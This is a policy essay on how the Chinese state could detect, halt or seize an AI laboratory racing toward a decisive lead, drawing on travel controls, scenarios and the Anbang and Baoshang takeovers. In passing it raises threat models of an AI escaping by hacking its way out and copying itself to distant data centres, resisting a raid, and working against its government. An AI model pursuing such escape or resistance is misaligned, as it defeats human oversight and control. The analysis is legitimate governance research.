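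Officials later extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by 吳 (2026) in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. 吳 describes the legal basis as State Council rules, in force since 15 September 2026, that let the authorities stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

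These controls do little for detection, but they could shorten the execution delay considerably. To compile the travel-ban list, officials must work out which people a laboratory depends on, and those people will probably be in China when the police want them. Relatives at home also give the state more leverage over a founder. However, a travel ban does not stop files from leaving, so a firm could copy its model to a foreign data centre while its whole staff stayed in Beijing.

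### Review before release

*China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* (Huang and Li) reports that regulators were discussing a stricter review in July 2026, which might require laboratories to delay a release or withhold a model from some groups of users, such as foreigners. If the review added serious technical tests to the existing content checks, officials would have their own evidence and would not have to rely on the firm's description of the model.

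However, like the existing filing rules, a review before release would miss a model that a firm kept for its own research. It could even encourage firms to keep models internal, because each month of waiting would make release less attractive. To catch a firm that was pulling ahead, the review requirement would have to cover unreleased models as well.

In July 2026, ChinaTalk published three scenarios in which Zhipu has built a fictional model, GLM 6, that is as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. In the first, Zhipu publishes the weights within hours of the launch. Officials learn what the model can do at the same time as everyone else, decide to tolerate it, and impose stricter licensing on later models.

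In the second scenario, organisations get access to the model in stages. Zhipu recognises the danger in its own tests and takes the model to the CAC. Ministries and large state companies use it first, to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Trusted technology firms get it two months later, and most other companies wait months more. The process is slow because no official wants to be responsible for what happens after release.

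In the third, the state keeps the model secret. A new rule makes companies report every major update and give the government access before anyone else. The Ministry of State Security and the army test GLM 6, and the CAC summons Zhipu's leaders two days after receiving it. Government bodies get the full model, while the public gets a weakened one. Four of ChinaTalk's writers gave their odds:

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | State secrecy |
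|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Zhang gave secrecy the highest odds because China has hidden strategic projects before, including its early nuclear weapons programme, and a model is easier to hide than a factory. Schneider thought Xi had learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state could not produce such breakthroughs itself. Zakaria was influenced by how little fuss officials had made over Kimi K3.

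Events since then have most closely resembled open release. The US House Homeland Security Committee says an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee was arguing for limits on Chinese models, but it also cited an American government standards agency that had rated Zhipu's model the most capable open model at hacking so far. Zhipu carried out security reviews before publishing the model, so events don't fully match the first scenario.

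These odds all concern what Beijing would do with a model that its maker was willing to release or hand over. In none of the scenarios does Zhipu hide the model to gain power over the state. The secrecy scenario is still useful for the timing test because it shows what detecting a model within a few days would require. The firm would have to report unreleased updates, and the government would need its own staff able to test them.

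### Merging the laboratories

Beijing could go much further and combine its AI companies. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, imagines that in mid-2026 China's leader sees the country falling behind the United States and nationalises AI research. Within a year the best researchers have joined a group led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and share their methods, data and chips. The group soon has almost half of China's AI computing power. Many of its chips, and more than 80% of new ones, go to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station, where the researchers will eventually live and work.

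No merger of this kind had happened by the middle of 2026, and Chinese developers are still competing and raising private money. The motive in the scenario is the race with America, not fear of a Chinese company. But central control would affect the timing test whatever its motive. Officials living beside the researchers could learn of a breakthrough early, and soldiers could close a single site much faster than police could close a dozen.

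A merger would also remove the rival laboratories whose AI the government could otherwise use to defend itself, and it would give the combined project most of the country's chips. The people running it would start with a larger lead than any private founder has now. State ownership would not guarantee control of the AI either. In both of the scenario's endings, China's most advanced AI works against the country's leaders.

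### What early control costs

Some of the people Beijing most wants to keep may leave before officials add them to a list. Bloomberg pointed out that the travel controls might force ambitious engineers to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Chinese researchers already overseas may hesitate to return. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh praised China's success in bringing talent home but said that these "might be one way journeys". The controls are too recent for anyone to have measured the loss.

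There is evidence that regulation can slow companies down. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said on ChinaTalk's podcast that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) worked out its rules for generative AI. Approval has since become more like registration, although companies still spend many hours on tests. Waiting for approval delays products and revenue more than research, since a company can keep experimenting in the meantime.

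Beijing has dropped a control to avoid slowing AI developers. The first draft of the 2023 rules would have required all training data to be accurate, comply with the state's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". Chinese developers were using material from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, some of which China censors, and doing without it would have set them back by months, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a *New York Times* report. The final rules applied the information controls only to the output of models available to the public, which mattered most to officials.

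That choice suggests Beijing would also resist a control that greatly slowed research, even one that protected the state against a firm. But Beijing's preferences can change. In December 2025 officials proposed a similar restriction on training data for companion chatbots. They had also slowed approvals of self-driving technology after a crash killed three students in March 2025. Because the crash was public, it gave officials a reason to accept slower progress that a laboratory quietly getting ahead would not.

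Close ties with the state can also make a company complacent. After the computer maker Lenovo won a large government contract in 1996, direct state purchases rose from 21% to 31% of its sales, and it had much less reason to innovate, according to research that Smith quotes. Huawei avoided this. Its founder declined further state loans because he feared nationalisation, and the company spent 6 billion yuan on 3G technology while the government was delaying China's 3G networks. The risk therefore seems to depend on how much of a firm's income comes from the state.

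Founders may try to evade controls. Beijing has made it harder to move a company abroad, as Manus did, but a founder who cannot leave can still tell fewer people about the firm's results. If he expects a resident official to report every promising result, he might move the best work to a small team and show the official only the rest. The control would then lengthen the detection delay, and officials might be less alert because they believed they had someone inside the firm.

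The official could also become a danger. Chinese investigators suspected a Tencent employee, Zhang Feng, of passing personal data from the messaging service WeChat to Sun Lijun, a vice-minister of public security, according to *Tencent executive held by China over links to corruption case*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Fox Business and based on unnamed sources. According to the Taipei Times (2021), Tencent denied that the case involved WeChat and said that Zhang had never held a senior position. If the suspicion was right, a senior police official had gained private access to a company's data. Private access to its best AI would be far more valuable, and a police chief who had it would already command armed officers. Beijing might therefore prevent a founder from gaining a decisive lead but give one of its own officials the chance to do so.

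### The case for light controls

Most of these drawbacks come from controls that restrict what people may do or let officials interfere. A duty to report would have much smaller drawbacks. Each month a developer could tell the CAC how much computing it used for internal research, how its best unreleased model performed on a fixed set of tests, and what share of its research AI was doing. Anthropic already publishes figures on AI's share of its research, so a developer can collect them. Zhipu warned investors in its listing documents about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations, but a monthly form would add little to that burden. Sheehan thinks China's system for checking content could take on tests for hacking ability "about as smoothly as a country can".

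The figures could give useful warning because they would show the pace of research before it produced a large lead. On the central estimates given earlier, software efficiency doubles in 4.5 months and then again in 3.4. Officials with monthly figures could therefore see, about eight months after the acceleration began, that the second doubling had taken about a month less than the first. Officials who instead compared the firm with its rivals might see nothing unusual for a year. Real measurements would be noisier, and one fast doubling might not convince anyone.

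A reporting rule could save even more time on the decision if it also let the CAC order a temporary halt. In the middle estimates, Beijing takes six months to reach a decision if it needs new powers and three weeks if it can use existing ones. Creating the power to order a halt in advance would therefore save about five months, and it would place almost no burden on developers until officials used it. Officials would still have to be willing to use it against a successful company.

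A founder who intended to defy the state would presumably falsify the reports. He would need help from the staff who compiled them, and any of them could report a clear breach to the authorities. Inspectors could also compare the figures with records from the firm's cloud provider. If they found a false figure, they could demand access to the firm's computers without first proving that its model was dangerous.

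## Taking over a firm after a lead appears

An inspector who catches a firm falsifying its reports may find that it is already far ahead. Officials would then have to rely on reactive seizure, which means taking over the firm, its leaders or its systems after noticing a dangerous lead. There is no public record of any government seizing an AI developer in this way, so the order of steps below is based on reasoning about what such a firm consists of. The nearest precedents are China's takeovers of private financial groups between 2018 and 2020.

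### The steps of a seizure

Police would probably start by arresting the people who can give orders inside the firm, such as the founder, the head of research and the engineers with the widest access to its computers. Officials already decide which AI staff need permission to travel, so they could find most of these people within hours. Arrests would stop new instructions, but experiments and any AI agents doing research on their own would keep running.

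Officials would have to cut the firm's outside communications as they took it over, because a model is easy to copy. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second could send out in under half an hour. State-owned carriers could quickly disconnect an office or a data centre, but they would have more trouble with an engineer who had a copy on a hard drive at home.

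Police are used to taking charge of a firm's premises and accounts. Officers would guard the doors, banks would freeze the firm's money, and officials would collect the company seals that make contracts binding in China. These steps would give the state formal control of the firm.

The models and computers would take longer to secure. Officials could switch off the machines they knew about within hours, but backups might sit on rented servers, in a foreign data centre or under another company's name. Going through the access records and questioning staff could take weeks. Wasil and colleagues warn that leaked or stolen weights could badly weaken a government's ability to respond. In their scenario, the company's safety staff also fear that the model could hack its way out and copy itself to a distant data centre, which arrests would not prevent.

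The last step is to keep essential staff working, which the earlier steps can make harder. For example, if the firm encrypts its storage, cutting the power stops the experiments, but officials may then need passwords to restart the machines, and the police might have detained the staff who know those passwords.

| Step | Likely time | What the state has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Detain the leaders | Hours | A firm without direction, whose computers are still running |
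| Cut outside communications | Hours for known connections | Less risk that someone copies the models |
| Take the premises and accounts | Hours to a day | Legal and physical control of the company |
| Secure the models and computers | Hours to switch off known machines, weeks to find every copy | A firm that has stopped |
| Keep essential staff working | Weeks to months | A firm that the state can use |

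*Times are judgements. They assume that the firm cannot yet resist by force or by hacking.*

### Anbang, Baoshang and Tomorrow

Anbang was China's third-largest insurer and had bought the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York. The authorities detained its chairman, Wu Xiaohui, in June 2017. The insurance regulator sent teams into the company that summer and found breaches of the law, according to China Banking News, but it did not take the company over until 23 February 2018. Caixin's *Anbang Taken Over by Insurance Regulator* (2018) reports that a group of 31 people, led by a senior official of the regulator, assumed the powers of the shareholders and the boards. Anbang then needed the group's consent for every contract, asset sale and public statement outside its ordinary insurance business, according to IREI's *Chinese government takes over hotel investor*.

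The group therefore had formal control of Anbang at once, but restructuring the company took the full two years that the regulator had allowed. The takeover ended on 22 February 2020. Three months later, Anbang's successor was still looking for long-term investors, according to Caixin's *Anbang’s Takeover Group Leader Nominated as Chairman of Successor Dajia* (2020).

Baoshang Bank, in Inner Mongolia, belonged to the financier Xiao Jianhua's conglomerate, Tomorrow Holding. The authorities placed Xiao under investigation in January 2017. That May, a task force found that Tomorrow had taken about 150 billion yuan (more than $20 billion) from the bank since 2005. Regulators took over the bank two years later, on 24 May 2019. Zhou Xuedong, the central bank official who led the takeover, later published an account that appears in English in Pekingnology's *How Tomorrow Group's Baoshang Bank Failed*.

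Zhou's account also suggests that a Party committee inside a company may not restrain its owner. Baoshang had one, but Zhou's team found that it had played almost no part for years and that the chairman made the decisions. Regulators also failed to stop the owner from emptying the bank. Senior local regulators had taken bribes, and some had borrowed heavily from the bank through companies they controlled.

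A large state bank took charge of Baoshang's daily business on the first day. The takeover team settled large creditors' claims within two weeks and only then began a full check of the bank's assets, according to Caixin's *Regulators Move to Restructure Troubled Baoshang Bank* (2019). A replacement bank opened on 30 April 2020, 11 months after the takeover.

Disagreements inside the government slowed the Baoshang rescue. *China's troubled Baoshang rescue exposes fault lines in bank reform drive* (Chen, Leng and Woo, 2020) cites two people with direct knowledge who said the central bank's move had surprised even the banking regulator. The regulator had met Baoshang monthly since 2017 to help it stay afloat. It later objected to the sale of some of the bank's branches, and the big state banks showed little interest in a majority stake.

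On 17 July 2020 regulators seized nine more financial companies linked to Tomorrow, with assets of nearly 1 trillion yuan. The same day, they named ten established financial firms to run the companies, according to Caixin's *China Seizes Multibillion-Dollar Firms Controlled by Fallen Tycoon* (2020). For about three years before the seizures, the authorities had been ordering Tomorrow to sell risky assets and return the money it had taken. Caixin's *How China Prevented a Local Bank Crisis From Snowballing* (2020) reports that regulators came to suspect Tomorrow of moving assets among its subsidiaries to gain time. They seized all nine companies at once because the businesses were so closely connected.

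| Group | First known action | Takeover | Time between | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anbang | June 2017: authorities detain the chairman | 23 Feb 2018 | About 8 months | Takeover ends after 2 years |
| Baoshang | May 2017: task force finds the missing money | 24 May 2019 | 2 years | Replacement bank opens after 11 months |
| Tomorrow's nine companies | Jan 2017: authorities investigate the founder | 17 July 2020 | 3½ years | Last insurer's business moves to a new owner after about 4 years |

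*The date for the last insurer comes from Asia Insurance Review's *Last of four Tomorrow insurers transfers operations to insurance start-up* (2024).*

Once Beijing had decided to act, it could take formal control of a large financial group in a day. But officials had known of serious problems for between eight months and three and a half years beforehand, which gave them time to learn about the companies. They also gained experience from one case to the next. Caixin's *Chinese Government Takes Over Bank Linked to Fallen Tycoon* (2019) noted that one of the two leaders of the Baoshang team had previously overseen the restructuring of a bank that belonged to Anbang. Nobody is known to have comparable experience of taking over an AI laboratory.

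### Why a laboratory is different from a bank

Most of a bank's assets are claims on other people, who usually have records of them too. Copying a file doesn't make a loan or an office building disappear. Baoshang told investors in 2015 that only 1.6% of its loans were bad, which was far too low, but investigators could still trace the missing money through 347 loans to 209 shell companies.

An AI firm's value lies in its models, its software tools and the people who know how to use them. A stolen copy of a model works as well as the original, and the firm's accounts would not show that it had been taken. If the firm never released the model, there may be no customer or business partner who could tell officials it existed. Some of the most useful knowledge, such as which experiments failed and why the team stopped trusting a particular test, may not be in any file.

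In other ways, a laboratory is easier to seize than a bank. Baoshang had 291 branches, more than 8,000 staff and nearly five million customers. Its takeover frightened other lenders, and borrowing costs jumped overnight. By private estimates, the central bank put up to 200 billion yuan into the market. An AI start-up has far fewer people and buildings, and closing it would not cause a run on the banks. Police could shut a laboratory faster than regulators could take over a bank, but officials would probably find the laboratory harder to run afterwards.

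### Stopping the firm or using its lead

To protect itself, the state may only need to stop the firm's research and prevent anyone from using its existing models. Officials could do this without understanding the models. They could order the electricity supplier to cut the firm's power. If the firm rents its computers, as Moonshot reportedly does from Alibaba, they could tell the cloud provider to close the firm's account.

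Halting a firm can therefore work even late in its progress. In the example of a firm that needs 17 months to get 24 months ahead, an order that took effect in the 16th month could still succeed, because the firm would depend on chips in a building that officials could reach. The order would fail if copies of the firm's AI were already running elsewhere, or if the firm had by then gained enough hacking or persuasive ability to prevent the raid.

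Beijing might also want the lead for itself, particularly if it thought the firm had overtaken the United States. It would then need researchers willing to keep working. Police can make an engineer come to work, but they cannot easily tell whether she is doing her best or secretly leaving a fault in the code. A founder who had agreed to stay on under supervision might persuade the staff to cooperate, so arresting him could help Beijing halt the firm's work but make it harder to continue that work under state control.

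In the financial takeovers, regulators found replacement managers at similar companies. China Life, a state insurer, helped run the largest of Tomorrow's insurers, and two China Life executives then took the top jobs at the successor, according to Yicai Global's *Huaxia Life's Successor Ruizhong Is Cleared for Business* (2023). The equivalent for DeepSeek might be engineers from Alibaba. They would understand the work, but the state would be giving one private firm's lead to another. Researchers from a state institute would avoid that problem, though they might need longer to learn the systems.

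The lead would also shrink while officials reorganised the firm. If the firm was six months ahead of its foreign competitors when the police arrived, a six-month shutdown would erase its lead, assuming the competitors continued at their normal pace. A state that wanted only to be safe from the firm could accept that loss.

### The argument that Beijing would steer first

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that Beijing would try to steer a laboratory long before seizing it. China has less need to take ownership because it can already influence its AI firms through security reviews, model registration, government purchasing, access to computing and informal instructions. A takeover might also ruin the laboratory, which could fall behind even with plenty of state-supplied chips if it lost its best researchers and had to answer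 to bureaucrats.

The essay lists five conditions under which Beijing might go further: a laboratory becomes indispensable and resists official guidance; a model causes a serious security or political incident; there is a war or a crisis over Taiwan; the United States crosses a dangerous threshold while China still relies on firms whose interests differ from the state's; or firms move their computing out of Beijing's control, for example to foreign data centres. According to the essay, officials would probably still begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and limits on computing. The essay describes China's main risk as too much steering rather than chaotic last-minute intervention.

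This is an analyst's forecast based largely on policy documents, but the financial cases support its account of how Beijing prefers to act. Regulators gave Baoshang monthly advice and told Tomorrow to fix its own problems before they seized anything. The cases also show that steering works poorly when a company only pretends to cooperate. Tomorrow sold some assets as ordered, but new debt problems kept appearing.

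A fast takeoff would make that weakness much more serious. In the 17-month example, two months of negotiation would set the state back very little early on, but far more near the end, when the firm's lead grows fastest. Steering would work better if officials began by limiting the firm's computing power, since that would slow its research while they decided what else to do.

### How officials could leave it too late

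The more successful the firm was, the more reason officials would have to keep it open. Closing it might end China's best chance of overtaking America, and the ministries and cities that had supported the firm would say so. Even with Baoshang, which was losing money, the authorities spent two years hoping its owner, Tomorrow, would repair it or someone would buy it. In June 2018 Tomorrow tried to sell about half its stake to a state-owned company in Shenzhen, but the deal fell through.

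Officials would also worry about being wrong. If they raided a laboratory over a test score that turned out to be wrong, some of its researchers might never return, and founders elsewhere would have a new reason to hide good results. Officials would feel safer waiting another month for better evidence, and waiting would often be the safer choice.

The firm might see the raid coming. The authorities detained Anbang's chairman about eight months before they took over the company. When they began investigating Xiao, Baoshang's chairman stayed outside China for a while before returning to cooperate. A laboratory's founder might notice new travel restrictions, unusual questions from the CAC or a sudden visit from inspectors. If the state steered the firm gradually, each step would give him another warning, and he would need less than an hour to send a model abroad.

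Beijing can keep a secret, as the surprise at the banking regulator suggests. But taking over a laboratory would require technical experts, and most of them have friends in the industry. A firm whose AI was very good at hacking might also read officials' messages. More thorough preparation would make a raid more likely to succeed if it stayed secret, but would also make a leak more likely.

Officials could avoid some of this by preparing before they suspected any particular firm, since a general emergency rehearsal would alarm a founder much less than an inspection of his own firm. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the American government write and rehearse response plans for specific AI emergencies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that governments must build the technical and legal means of halting AI development before they need them. The paper is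 about an international halt, and it lists how to design an emergency response plan as an open research question.

### How long execution might take

The execution delay depends on whether officials want to stop the firm or use it. These figures are judgements based on the steps and cases above.

| Aim | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the firm | 1 day | 1 week | 1 month |
| Gain working control | 1 month | 4 months | 12 months |

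Regulators took formal control of Tomorrow's nine companies in one day. The low figure for halting is based on the assumption that police could take over a laboratory just as quickly if all its computers were in known places. The middle figure adds several days to find rented servers and check that nobody was still running the models. At the high end, officials would spend a month tracking down hidden copies, and they might never finish if a copy had reached a country that refused to help.

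The low figure for working control assumes the founder and most of the staff cooperate. In the middle case, officials need about a month to secure the systems and another three to get a reduced team doing useful research again. The high figure applies if the essential people refuse to work and the state has to assemble a new team, which might never match the old one. It is close to the 11 months it took to open Baoshang's replacement.

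## Comparing the times and choosing when to act

The state has to react before a firm gains a decisive lead. By the lead formula, gaining one takes 22 months at twice the firm's normal speed, 5.5 months at five times and 2 months at twelve times. Suppose the state would react in 1 month if everything went well, 4 months in an ordinary case and 9 months if things went badly. Suppose also that early controls would cut these times to 0.5, 1.5 and 4 months.

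| Early controls | Reaction time | Firm needs 22 months | Firm needs 5.5 months | Firm needs 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 month | In time | In time | In time |
| No | 4 months | In time | In time | Late |
| No | 9 months | In time | Late | Late |
| Yes | 0.5 months | In time | In time | In time |
| Yes | 1.5 months | In time | In time | In time |
| Yes | 4 months | In time | In time | Late |

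The state acts in time in six of the nine pairings without early controls and in eight with them. The controls make no difference against a firm that needs 22 months, which even the slowest state could stop without them. They let the slowest state stop a firm that needs 5.5 months, and a medium-speed state stop one that needs two months. Even with the controls, the slowest state would be too late to stop the fastest firm.

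Counting pairings this way weights them equally, which is only an illustration. If the firm had a 70% chance of needing 22 months, a 20% chance of needing 5.5 and a 10% chance of needing two, early controls would raise the state's chance of acting in time from 87% to 97%. If those chances were 10%, 30% and 60%, the controls would raise it from 50% to 80%. Early controls therefore help more if takeoff is fast, although a firm that needed only a week would beat the state with or without them.

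### Using the delays estimated earlier

The evidence on each delay suggests longer reaction times than these round numbers. If officials want only to halt the firm and already have the powers they need, the three delays add up to about 5.9 months on the middle estimates, 1.1 on the low ones and 17 on the high ones. With these figures, the state acts in time in five of the nine pairings. In the middle case, it acts less than two weeks too late to stop the firm that needs 5.5 months.

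Removing one delay at a time shows which matters most:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Pairings in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three delays as estimated | 1.1 | 5.9 | 17 | 5 of 9 |
| Officials detect the danger at once | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Officials decide at once | 1.0 | 5.2 | 13 | 6 of 9 |
| Officials halt the firm at once | 1.1 | 5.7 | 16 | 5 of 9 |
| Officials need new powers first | 2.2 | 11.2 | 22 | 3 of 9 |

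*Reaction times in months. A tie counts as late.*

Detection matters most by a wide margin, unless the state has to create new powers. In the middle case, officials would take five months to believe there was a problem, so quicker decisions and better-trained police would be useless against a firm that needs two months. If the state has to create new powers, its decision delay in the middle case is six months, longer than the detection delay.

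The detection delay is also the least certain of the three, because it has no close precedents. If its middle figure were three months rather than five, the state would act in time in six pairings.

### Why a fast firm may be harder to catch

In the tables, the firm's speed and the state's reaction time are independent, but the AI that speeds up a firm's research could also help the firm hide it. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI workers could replace the people whose strikes or disobedience might otherwise stop a coup. This would also remove people who might warn the authorities. Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical company in which only an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest system. A laboratory that needed hundreds of people to make progress could not restrict knowledge to such a small group.

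Officials would also get less done for each month of progress the firm made. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term "asymmetric acceleration" for technology speeding up while human thinking and institutional schedules do not. The paper compares a tenfold acceleration to living through a century of normal technological change while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help officials keep up, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do. If a firm were moving at five times normal speed, it would make 15 weeks of normal progress during three weeks of discussion in Beijing.

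If the fastest firm is always the hardest to detect, the state would take 17 months to react to the firm that needs two, 5.9 months to react to the firm that needs 5.5, and 1.1 months to react to the slowest. It would be in time in only one case out of three. If fast firms instead revealed themselves through startling results, the state would take 1.1 months to react to the fastest firm and 17 months to react to the slowest, and would be in time in two cases out of three. The lower figure is more relevant here because a firm that intended to defy the state would try to hide.

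### When early control is worth its cost

Let q be the chance that a firm tries to use a decisive lead against the state, H the harm if it succeeds, and C the cost of early control. In the first table, early control raises the share of pairings in which the state is in time by two-ninths. It therefore pays if

**q × (2/9) × H > C**

where q and C cover the same period, and H and C are in the same units. If q is 5%, C must be below about 1.1% of H. For example, if officials valued the harm at 10 trillion yuan, they should pay no more than about 110 billion yuan for early control.

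The 5% is an assumption, and q has to include the chance that any firm gets far enough ahead to try. If q were 0.5%, the limit on C would fall to about 0.11% of H.

The gain of two-ninths is also uncertain. If a reporting duty removed the three months in which news stays inside the firm in the middle case, and halved the 12-month detection delay in the high case, the state's reaction times would be 1.1, 2.9 and 11 months. The state would then react in time in six of the nine pairings instead of five, a gain of only one-ninth, and C would have to be below about 0.6% of H. But if officials would otherwise have needed new powers, and the early control supplied them, the number of pairings would rise from three to six, and the limit would be about 1.7%.

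This rule favours controls with few drawbacks. A monthly report on internal research would probably be justified even if q were very small, while merging the laboratories or keeping their best staff from travelling might not be. The rule also assumes that a firm always succeeds if the state is late, and that control does not affect the firm's intentions. In practice, a strict control might deter one founder but lead another to start hiding results.

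Party leaders might consider losing power so terrible that almost any control would pass the test. But control could also cause China to fall behind the United States, which they might consider nearly as bad. The rule cannot be used to decide how they should weigh these two outcomes.

### Acting before the danger is clear

Officials would have to impose early controls before anything had gone wrong. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control early, when society does not yet know enough about its harms to justify control. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

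A technology usually becomes harder to control because people and companies come to depend on it and defend it. A successful Chinese AI firm would have such defenders too. Unlike Collingridge's usual examples, such as cars and nuclear power, a firm with a decisive lead could also resist the state directly.

Governments can sometimes overcome the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, distinguishes between knowing enough about a risk and being able to control it. Engineers could not calculate the chance of a rare nuclear accident very reliably. But the danger was concentrated in a few plants run by competent organisations, and almost everyone agreed that it needed strict control. Governments and operators therefore added several layers of protection without waiting for better knowledge. In the 1970s, biologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different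 organisms while they assessed the danger.

The article lists AI among the harder cases because the term covers so many activities that a rule can easily miss its target. China's leading developers share some of the features that made nuclear power manageable, because they are few and their computers are in known data centres. A rule about automated research at the five largest developers would be much closer to nuclear regulation than a rule about AI in general. Unlike with nuclear power, though, there is no agreement that strict control is necessary.

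Officials might also interpret uncertain evidence too hopefully. The article discusses an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure pushes the estimate upwards. An AI laboratory's supporters would have a similar reason to argue that its progress was harmless.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep technology controllable. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping options open, making decisions easier to correct and preventing a technology from becoming too entrenched. For Beijing, keeping options open would mean having several competing laboratories, so that it could close one without losing the whole industry, which is another reason not to merge them.

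### Why the firm could not simply promise to obey

A founder who saw his firm pulling ahead might offer to share the laboratory's benefits with the state if officials left it alone. Both sides could gain, because a raid might destroy much of what made the laboratory valuable. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why such a bargain can fail even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is. Once the weaker side is strong, it can break its promise and demand more. The stronger side foresees this and acts while it still has the advantage.

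Powell is mainly concerned with wars between countries, but he finds the same problem in models of coups and civil wars. In his simplest case, the rising side's chance of winning a fight is about to increase by Δ, and fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever the two sides are competing for. If both care enough about the future, the declining side is sure to prefer fighting now when

**Δ × (1 − d) > d**

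Suppose a raid would destroy 20% of the value at stake. Officials would then prefer to raid the firm if they expected its chance of successfully defying them to rise by more than 25 percentage points before they could act again. If a raid would destroy half the value, the chance would have to rise by more than 100 points, which is impossible, so this condition could never justify a raid. The more a firm's value depends on staff who might refuse to work for the state, the longer officials may keep bargaining.

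Speed matters because the condition depends on how far power shifts between opportunities to act. If takeoff takes two years, each shift may be small enough for the bargain to survive, but in a two-month takeoff all of the change could happen between two meetings. A slow bureaucracy makes each shift larger, which gives the state more reason to act early.

The founder has the same difficulty trusting the state. If he reports a breakthrough, officials might take over the firm, and no Chinese court would hold Beijing to a promise to leave him in charge. So even a founder who doesn't plan to defy the state has some reason to keep quiet.

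Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that if a rising side's rival can see its military build-up perfectly, the threat of attack deters the build-up and there is no war. If the rival cannot see it, the rising side may try to finish before anyone notices, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. Reliable reports on internal research could therefore protect innocent firms from a mistaken raid and the state from a hostile firm. They could also lower q, since a founder who expected officials to notice would have less reason to try.

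The comparison with a military build-up is limited, however, because a government chooses to build weapons and a threat can change its mind, while a firm's research might speed up through ordinary commercial work that it already had good reason to do. Officials could see the acceleration clearly but be unable to deter it without holding back research they wanted.

### Whether timing is the main way leverage would fail

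Most of the state's powers, such as arrests and power cuts, work only while the firm relies on people and chips inside China. An order that would succeed one month could therefore fail two months later, even though the state's legal powers had not changed.

Even if the state acted promptly, it might be unable to use what it had seized. The Cairo Review argues that compulsion would not be enough, because Chinese laboratories also need commercial customers, freedom to experiment and contact with other researchers.

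The state might also depend on the firm too much to act against it. Stix and colleagues describe how a company could unintentionally gain political power if a government came to rely on its AI for critical operations. This danger seems smaller in China at present, since The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry. American laboratories, by contrast, already supply models to the Pentagon and intelligence agencies.

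In hindsight, almost any failure can look like the result of acting too late. A stricter test of the claim about timing is whether the same officials, with the same beliefs and resources, would have succeeded if they had received the information a few months earlier.

| Failure | Would earlier action cure it? |
|---|---|
| The firm copies its models abroad before the raid | Yes |
| The firm's AI becomes able to stop the raid | Yes |
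| Officials lack the legal power they need | Yes, if they have time to create it |
| Ministries disagree about what to do | Partly: they would have longer to agree, but might still refuse |
| The state depends on the firm's models | Only if officials act before the dependence develops |
| The state cannot run the laboratory it has seized | Mostly no, though it could train people in advance |
| Researchers leave or stop trying | No, and acting on weak evidence could drive more of them away |
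| Officials misuse the AI themselves | No |

Timing would therefore be the main problem for a state that only wanted to protect itself. If it halted the firm in time, it would be safe from that firm even if the researchers left and the models went unused. If it also wanted to keep the laboratory's lead, other problems would be at least as important as timing, and it would need more time. Using the earlier estimates for working control, the state would take about 2.1, 9.7 or 28 months to react, and would be in time in only three of the nine pairings.

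Disagreement between officials is the hardest failure to classify because it delays the state, but more warning may not help if some ministries want the firm to continue. Officials waited two years to seize Baoshang Bank even though they knew about the missing money. They still gained control because the bank was not becoming harder to seize every month. An AI firm might become harder to control with time, and the same reluctance could then leave the state unable to stop it. Better detection would not solve that problem unless officials had also agreed in advance on when to act.

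### Combining early controls with a takeover plan

Beijing has options between strict control now and a raid later. It could require developers to report on their internal research. It could also agree on what would count as a warning and prepare a takeover that it might never carry out.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of preparation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. They advise governments to make contingency plans with explicit triggers, such as when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They consider the share of AI research that is automated the most relevant early sign of a rapid gain in capability. Developers can measure it best, and outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be much less reliable. Language models drafted most of the report under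 the direction of human researchers. Its advice is mainly for American policymakers, but the reasoning also applies to China.

A trigger at 50% might come too late if a Chinese firm's share rose as quickly as Anthropic's did in 2026. Officials could set a lower trigger, but that would cause more false alarms, so a sensible first response would be an inspection rather than a raid.

Officials could next limit the firm's computing power. Suppose a firm starts two months ahead of its rivals, moves at five times normal speed and needs a 24-month lead. After three months it is 14 months ahead and would reach 24 in another two and a half months. If officials then cut its speed to three times normal, it would take five months instead. They would gain two and a half months to investigate without arresting anyone or closing the laboratory.

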